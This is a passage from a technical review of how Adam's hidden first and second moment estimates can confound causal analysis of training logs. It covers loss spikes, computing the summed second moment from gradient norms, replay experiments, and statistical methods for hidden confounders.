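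*K2-V2* says that loss spikes often come from a mix of aggressive learning-rate schedules and lag in Adam's first or second moment. The report doesn't test this general explanation on its own run, since it shows loss, gradient norm and parameter norm but no measurements of m or v.

In *COPUS* (2026), a paper on changing the batch size during training, the learning rate rose as soon as the batch size increased, but v lagged and still reflected the earlier gradients. *COPUS* attributes the brief loss spikes that followed to this mismatch. But larger batches have less noise and therefore smaller gradients, so the old v would usually be too large and would shorten the steps. The higher learning rate is a more likely trigger, and v takes several steps to adapt to it. In a log, the gradient norm might fall just before the loss spiked, although the change in batch size and learning rate would have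 caused both.

### Comparing the current gradients with v

An older study did record v. Wortsman, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*, trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with text. The runs lasted 20,000 steps and, by default, did not clip gradients. At each step, the team calculated how far the current squared gradients in a layer exceeded their running average:

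ratio = √(average of g² / v)

The ratio is around 1 when v estimates the current squared gradients well. The team counted a jump when the ratio reached 2.3, and a loss spike when the loss exceeded its running mean by 3.2 running standard deviations more than once within ten steps.

A jump in the patch embedding, the layer that first processes pieces of the image, came one to eight steps before 14 of 15 loss spikes for the ViT-Huge model and 13 of 15 for the smaller ViT-Large. (The paper's main text gives the total as 28 of 30, one more than these counts.) Wortsman and colleagues estimate that any one spike had about a 1% probability of following a jump this closely by chance. When they repeated the ViT-Huge analysis with a layer from the middle of the network, none of the loss spikes followed a jump.

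A jump in the ratio almost always preceded a loss spike, but about four in five of the 76 jumps in the ViT-Huge runs were not followed by a detected spike.

The ratio also depends on the current gradient, so a jump in it does not by itself show that v matters. With β2 = 0.999, v barely changes in one step, and a ratio of 2.3 mostly means the layer's gradients are 2.3 times their recent typical size. A log of that layer's gradient norm might have served almost as well as a warning.

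Experiments that changed the optimizer provided better evidence. Lowering β2, which lets v adapt faster, removed the loss spikes. Update clipping, which divides a layer's learning rate by the ratio whenever the ratio is above 1, also removed them. Ordinary gradient clipping removed the instability too, but update clipping gave better accuracy. All three limit the step that follows a sudden rise in gradient size, so Wortsman and colleagues' results support the view that large gradients can affect later loss by changing update size. The β2 comparison is the most direct evidence that v is involved.

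The delay of one to eight steps is similar in length to the ten-step window in *K2-Horizon*, but neither measures the memory length of v, which is 1,000 steps at β2 = 0.999.

### Hidden phases inferred from the weights

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, used hidden Markov models to infer phases of training from 14 statistics of the weights and biases, such as their norms, means and variances. These models assume that a run moves between a small number of unrecorded states, each with its own typical measurements. The statistics did not include gradients or Adam's moments, although most of the training tasks used AdamW.

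For most tasks, the team trained 40 networks with different random seeds and checked whether the time a network spent in each state was related to how soon it reached a set accuracy. Time in the states explained 97.7% of the variation between runs for a small transformer that learned modular addition, but only 9.4% for a standard image classifier on CIFAR-100, where every run passed through the same states in the same order.

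The regression describes completed runs and does not forecast them. A network that learns slowly tends to stay longer in the early states, which can make the fit look better. The hidden states summarize the weights and are not estimates of Adam's m and v. Still, the method can find differences between runs that don't show up in the loss. In five BERT training runs, for example, the average weight took two different paths while the loss fell at about the same rate in all of them.

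Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) asked how well recent weight changes predict the next ones in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*. One of their measures is the share of weights whose latest change has the same sign as their total change over the following period. Random signs would give a value of 0.5.

In Pythia-70M, a small language model, this share began to rise for one group of attention weights around step 50,000, close to when the smoothed loss was lowest. It peaked near step 75,000, after the loss had started to rise, and then fell. Wang and colleagues call the match in timing a retrospective correspondence and say it is not evidence that either event caused the other.

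This study's measures use only the history of the weights, so it did not observe the moments either. The Pythia checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, and each measurement extended five checkpoints, or 5,000 steps, ahead. Even at β2 = 0.999, a gradient's contribution to v falls to less than 1% of its original size after 5,000 steps. The correspondence therefore concerns changes over much longer periods than those Adam's moments average over.

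### Ordinary stretches without spikes

No published study appears to test whether gradient norm predicts later loss in spike-free stretches of Adam training. Four arXiv searches found none, with or without controls for m and v. The evidence from large runs is about spikes, and studies of spike-free training examine other quantities or compare measurements taken at the same time.

*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) has the closest lagged comparison. It correlates validation loss, at different lags, with a measure of how sharply the main directions in a series of weight updates stand out from the noise. Validation loss appeared to lead when the windows of updates were short, and the update measure appeared to lead when they were long. The method subtracts a cubic curve from each series before correlating them, then picks the lag with the largest correlation, positive or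 negative. A slow wave left in both series can produce a positive peak at one lag and a negative peak at another, so a small change in the analysis could reverse the apparent order.

*Towards Understanding the Optimization Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2025) correlates a model's fitting error with theoretical bounds on that error at the same moment in training, using sliding windows of 50 points. In its theory, gradient norm controls the fitting error only when another quantity, the structural error, stays constant. The relation between gradient norm and loss can therefore change as the network changes, even when both are measured at the same time.

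The standard diagnostics listed in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) include the correlation between each loss and the next, and the mean, spread and maximum of the gradient norm, but not the correlation between gradient norm and later loss. The paper uses the learning rate and the raw gradient norm to calculate the size of updates relative to the weights. Under Adam, that figure can change while the actual update stays the same.

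The K2 Team has released the training logs of all six K2-Horizon models, which may allow a better test. Within each of two pairs, the models were trained on identical batches at every step. Comparing the models in a pair could remove much of the variation in loss that comes from difficult batches, which would make a small effect of earlier gradient norms easier to detect.

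## Ways to tell shared memory from direct influence

Although most training logs leave out v, a log with every gradient norm contains enough information to calculate its total. For parameter i, Adam's second recursion is

vₜ,ᵢ = β2 · vₜ₋₁,ᵢ + (1 − β2) · gₜ,ᵢ²

Summing over all parameters turns the squared gradients into the squared gradient norm. If V is the sum of v over parameters, then

Vₜ = β2 · Vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β2) · ‖gₜ‖²

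Adam receives the clipped gradient, so ‖gₜ‖ here is the smaller of the logged norm and the clipping threshold. The next table starts from V = 0, with β2 = 0.95 and a threshold of 1, which clips the gradient at step 3.

| Step | Logged norm | Norm Adam receives | Its square | V | V after bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.0180 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.0491 | 0.504 |
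| 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.0966 | 0.678 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1043 | 0.562 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.1071 | 0.473 |

An analyst who forgot the clipping would get 2.07 at step 5, more than four times the true value.

The result is exact, apart from rounding, only if the log has an entry for every step and shows which steps the optimizer skipped, since V doesn't change on those. If the log starts partway through a run, the contribution of V's unknown starting value shrinks by a factor of β2 each step. At β2 = 0.95, less than 1% of it remains after 100 steps, but at β2 = 0.999 it takes about 4,600 steps to fall to 1%.

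V is useful in a Granger regression because it summarizes the full history of the squared gradient norm in one number. With β2 = 0.999, covering that history with separate lags would take thousands of coefficients.

### What the total leaves out

If the log has a layer's gradient norm, the same calculation works for that layer after multiplying the norm by the factor that clipping applied to the whole gradient. This would recover every denominator for NovoGrad, the optimizer used in *Jasper* (2019), a paper on speech recognition, because NovoGrad keeps one second moment per layer, a running average of the layer's squared gradient norm. Adam keeps one per parameter, so the layer total does not show how v is spread within the layer.

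The update size can depend heavily on how the second moments are spread across parameters. Suppose two parameters both have a first moment of 0.1, and their second moments add up to 1. If the second moments are 0.5 and 0.5, the update size is 0.14. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.71.

The norm of m is also missing, because it depends on the angles between successive gradients:

‖mₜ‖² = β1² · ‖mₜ₋₁‖² + (1 − β1)² · ‖gₜ‖² + 2β1(1 − β1) · ‖mₜ₋₁‖ · ‖gₜ‖ · cos

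Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the new gradient and the old m. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. If the gradient norm is always 1, V settles at 1. With β1 at 0.9, the norm of m can then settle anywhere from 0.05, when the gradients reverse at every step, to 1, when they all point the same way.

### Measurements worth adding

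The most valuable addition to the logs is each layer's update norm before multiplication by the learning rate, because it can't be calculated from the norms of m and √v. If this norm stays flat after a gradient spike, the spike did not affect later loss by changing the length of that layer's steps, though it could still have changed their direction.

The norm of m helps locate the source of a change in update size. If updates grow while the norm of m stays flat, the cause is probably in the denominator. If the norms of m and the gradient are logged at every step, the equation above also gives the cosine between the gradient and the previous m. For example, if the norm of m rises from 0.23 to 0.27 while the gradient norm is 1 and β1 is 0.9, the cosine is 0.48.

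When the gradient norm is rising, a strongly negative cosine between the gradient and m suggests oscillation across a sharply curved direction, while a positive one suggests a consistent slope that is getting steeper. The cosine has to be computed with m from before the current gradient is added. Otherwise, a gradient that reverses at every step would have a cosine of 1 with m, because the newest gradient determines m's sign.

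The norm of √v is the square root of V, so it can be computed from a log that has every layer's gradient norm at every step. If the log has an entry only every ten steps, the norm of √v is well worth adding. If this norm varies by only 1% in a layer, the overall level of v cannot explain a 30% change in that layer's updates, although a change in how v is distributed across the layer's parameters still could.

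Recording all this throughout a large run may be too slow, but an engineer can record it in short windows. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* also recommends saving the moments wherever an experiment branches, so that others can check which state each branch started from.

### What adjusting for v removes

Adding v to a regression is correct when v is a common cause, but not when v mediates the effect being tested. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, illustrates a hidden mediator with a chain of five series, each affecting the next. When the third series is missing, a Granger test finds a direct link from the second to the fourth. The test statistic grew from 19 with 2,000 points to 800 with 50,000. The second series does affect the fourth, but only through the third. Adding the third series to the regression would remove the link, and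 an analyst might wrongly conclude that the second has no effect on the fourth.

To separate shared memory from direct influence in Adam, a regression should adjust for the moment estimates as they were before the supposed cause. For example, to estimate how the gradient at step 100 affects later loss, the regression should include v, the second-moment estimate, from step 99. Values of v from step 100 onward already include that gradient, so adjusting for them would remove the part of its effect that passes through v.

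The problem is worse for update size, because in plain Adam the moments at step 100 fully determine that step's normalized update. If a regression could adjust for the moments completely, no variation in the update would remain for estimating its effect. If it adjusts only for summaries such as V, the remaining variation comes from parts of the moments that the summaries miss, and those parts also affect later updates. Separating the update's effect from that of the moments therefore requires an experiment.

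### Experiments, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a log shows that large updates tend to come before a faster fall in loss over the next 20 steps. Under the shared-memory explanation, √v is small and keeps the later updates large too. Under the direct explanation, the first update moves the weights to a region where the loss falls faster. The two explanations make different predictions.

| Experiment | Expected under shared memory | Expected under direct influence |
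|---|---|---|
| Raise β2 from 0.95 to 0.98 | The relation lasts longer | The lags stay the same |
| Set β1 equal to β2 | The part due to slow drift in gradient size disappears | The relation stays |
| Train with plain SGD | The relation disappears | The relation stays |
| Replay the same batches with one larger update | Later loss changes little | Later loss changes as much as the log predicts |
| Replay the same batches with the same first update but a different v afterwards | Later loss changes a lot | Later loss changes little |

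Raising β2 from 0.95 to 0.98 lengthens the half-life of v from 13.5 to 34 steps, so a relation that depends on v should fade more slowly. If the two runs branch from one checkpoint, it is best to leave out about the first 150 steps, because v still contains gradients from before the change. A lag that changes with β2 shows that v is involved, but it doesn't rule out a real influence, because the real feedback loop between oscillation and v also slows down as β2 rises. A higher β2 can also make loss spikes more likely, which would change the data the analyst is comparing.

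Setting Adam's two decay rates equal removes the magnitude lag that Fernández-Hernández and colleagues isolated, so this test is useful mainly for runs with β2 = 0.999, where the lag is large enough to matter. But lowering β2 from 0.999 to 0.9 also shortens the memory of v a hundredfold. A third run at β2 = 0.95 helps to separate the two changes. If the relation between the logged quantities has already disappeared at that value, the shorter memory is responsible, not the exact equality of the decay rates.

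A relation that survives tying is weak evidence of direct influence, because m and v are still common causes of later updates. Tying can also improve stability, so the relation might disappear simply because the run has fewer spikes. Zhou and colleagues cite studies in which mismatched memories destabilized updates and tied or nearly tied ones improved stability.

Comparing Adam with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can help separate shared memory from direct influence, because plain SGD multiplies the current gradient by the learning rate and stores no averages. SGD with momentum keeps an average like m but not v, so running both versions can show which moment matters. Switching to plain SGD is a drastic change, however, because it makes update size proportional to gradient norm and soon takes the weights to regions that Adam would not have visited.

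The weights can also preserve a relation after the moments are cleared. Takahashi continued training his two groups of small networks with their existing Adam moments, with fresh moments or with plain SGD. After 50 updates, the groups still differed under fresh Adam and under SGD, so part of the difference was in the weights. In a later set of 32 paired runs, clearing the moments at β2 = 0.9 increased the difference, so the old moments had been masking some of it. A relation that persists under SGD may therefore come from the weights as a common cause. If a relation appears only under SGD, it may have existed earlier but been masked by the moments.

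The strongest test is to change one thing at a checkpoint and replay the same batches. In the earlier example of two runs on the same slope, an experimenter could set the first update and the later v independently. The table shows how much the loss falls over ten steps for each combination.

| | Later v = 1 | Later v = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First update 0.01 | 0.100 | 0.055 |
| First update 0.005 | 0.095 | 0.050 |

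Here the two effects simply add up. In a real network they might not, which is a reason to run all four combinations.

To change only the first update, the experimenter can double the learning rate for one step, since this leaves that step's gradient, m and v untouched. To change only the later v, the options include:

- **Removing one spike.** A gradient from k steps ago contributes (1 − β2) · β2ᵏ · g² to each parameter's v. If the program saved that gradient, it can subtract the contribution exactly. Comparing this branch with an unchanged one measures what the spike does through v from then on.
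- **Replacing the history.** The program can freeze the weights, average the squared gradients over a hundred or so other batches, and use the result as v. This removes the history but keeps a realistic scale for every parameter. It also removes whatever oscillation had added to v, because the weights do not move while the program collects the gradients.
- **Resetting v to zero.** This is the easiest option but the hardest to interpret, because it can cause a burst of large updates. If the learning rate warms up again afterwards, *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* applies the same warmup to the branch that kept its moments.

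*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes controls for this kind of replay, although its own intervention was a temporary increase in weight decay. Each checkpoint gets three pairs of branches, and both branches in a pair restore the same optimizer state and use the same precomputed sequence of batches. Before measuring anything, the program runs an unchanged branch twice from an early, a middle and a late checkpoint. The two runs must agree in every bit of the weights, optimizer state and outputs, because runs that have already diverged can still round to the same accuracy.

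Even with perfect replay, training can amplify a tiny change into a large difference, as Liu and colleagues found. A third branch with a very small random change to v shows how much of the difference any disturbance would cause. Short windows also help, because the difference has less time to grow.

Using moments from another run can separate the effect of a particular gradient history from the effect of having any history. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* compared groups of networks that combined weights from two runs. On modular addition, the gap between groups was 0.34 with fresh moments and 0.25 with moments from either original run. Starting with existing moments therefore narrowed the gap, apparently regardless of which run they came from.

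### Statistical methods for hidden series

An analyst who can't run experiments must rely on assumptions about the hidden series. Most methods for time series assume causal sufficiency, which *Causal Discovery from Temporal Data* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines as having measured every common cause of the measured variables. A log without the moments violates this assumption. Many methods also assume faithfulness, which rules out influences that exactly cancel. This assumption is doubtful here too, because old gradients may be linked to loss spikes in two opposing ways.

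*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that when variables are normally distributed, a stronger hidden cause and a weaker direct effect can produce exactly the same data as the reverse.

Geiger and colleagues, whose example of a false arrow appeared earlier, prove that two sets of conditions make the true links recoverable. Both assume that each series depends linearly on the previous step, and that there are no more hidden series than measured ones. Apart from some rare exceptions:

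- If the noise in every series, including the hidden ones, is independent and not normally distributed, the data determine the links between the measured series uniquely.
- If the measured series do not affect the hidden ones, the noise can have any distribution, but the data only narrow the links down to a finite list. For three metrics, the list can have up to 20 candidates.

Adam violates the second condition because gradients feed into v. The first condition allows such feedback, and gradient noise with large spikes is plausibly far from normally distributed. But the old v and the new gradient completely determine the new v, so v has no noise independent of the gradient's. Adam also has millions of hidden values, compared with a handful of metrics, and it divides by √v, a nonlinear operation.

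The method also needs a lot of data. In simulations with one measured and one hidden series under the second condition, Geiger and colleagues needed at least 1,000 points for reasonable estimates. They suggest testing the model by checking whether a certain combination of recent values is independent of older ones, as it implies. The check failed on 340 months of cheese and butter prices, correctly indicating that the model was probably wrong. A training log should go through the same check.

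*A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence* (Arai, 2019) handles a simpler kind of hidden cause, in which random shocks reach two series at different times. To test whether Y affects X, the method first predicts Y from its own past and uses the errors to estimate the shocks. It then adds those estimates to the regression for X and checks whether past Y still helps predict X. In simulations, the ordinary test detected false influences more often as the sample grew, while Arai's method did not. However, Arai's method was less likely to detect a true influence, except at sample sizes where both tests nearly always succeeded.

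This method could work when a difficult batch raises one metric immediately and another a step later. It isn't suitable for v, because Arai assumes that the hidden input has no memory and that X does not affect Y. Y must also depend on its own past, because otherwise Y and its shocks are the same series and the regression cannot separate them.

Newer methods relax some of these assumptions, but the ones that estimate effects mostly still assume that no measured series affects a hidden one, which is false for Adam. *Using Time Structure to Estimate Causal Effects* (Hochsprung, Runge and Gerhardus, 2025) makes this assumption and shows how to recover direct effects from correlations at several lags, given prior knowledge of which series affect which. Calculating V from the log would not satisfy the assumption, because updates also change the weights, which are hidden too.

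*Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares several versions of a system, some with an altered link. The link must differ in at least one version but fewer than half, so in one to four of ten training runs. A true influence should respond to the change, while a false one stays the same if the hidden pathway does. Changing β2 would break this condition because it alters the hidden pathway. Zhang and colleagues also assume that measured series do not affect hidden ones.

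Other methods can only warn that hidden memory may be present. Adedayo (2026), in *Conditioning-Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Memory in Temporal Causal Discovery*, reruns a Granger-style test with more and more past steps and checks whether the causal arrows change. The arrows never changed in simulations without hidden memory. With a persistent hidden driver, they changed in all ten runs for one version of the test and in eight of ten for another. Missing lags, measurement noise or a drifting process can produce the same warning. Adedayo went up to seven past steps, which is far too few for v at β2 = 0.999. A training log would need tests with perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 past steps. We already know that Adam has a hidden common cause, and the two other methods Elvira describes, tsFCI and LPCMCI, can mark a link as possibly due to such a cause but cannot reconstruct it.

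State-space models go further by including the hidden series and estimating how they behave. According to Elvira, this usually requires knowing how the hidden series produce the measurements, or which links are impossible. In the five-series chain, such a model recovered the missing series when the number of series was set to five, but not when it was set to four. For Adam, it helps that the equations for m and v are known exactly, but the equations for the weights and the curvature around them are not. A model that left out the weights and curvature could attribute their effects to v.

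The most promising statistical approach for training uses an instrument, a variable that affects the supposed cause but has no other connection to the outcome. *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (Thams, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual method fails if the instrument has memory, because its past values also affect the outcome by other routes. A training program can create an instrument without memory by multiplying each update by an independent random factor, for example between 0.9 and 1.1. The moments cannot influence that factor, so any average relation between it and later loss is an effect of step length. Each change would have a small effect compared with the noise in the loss, so the analyst would need many steps, but the run could otherwise continue as usual.
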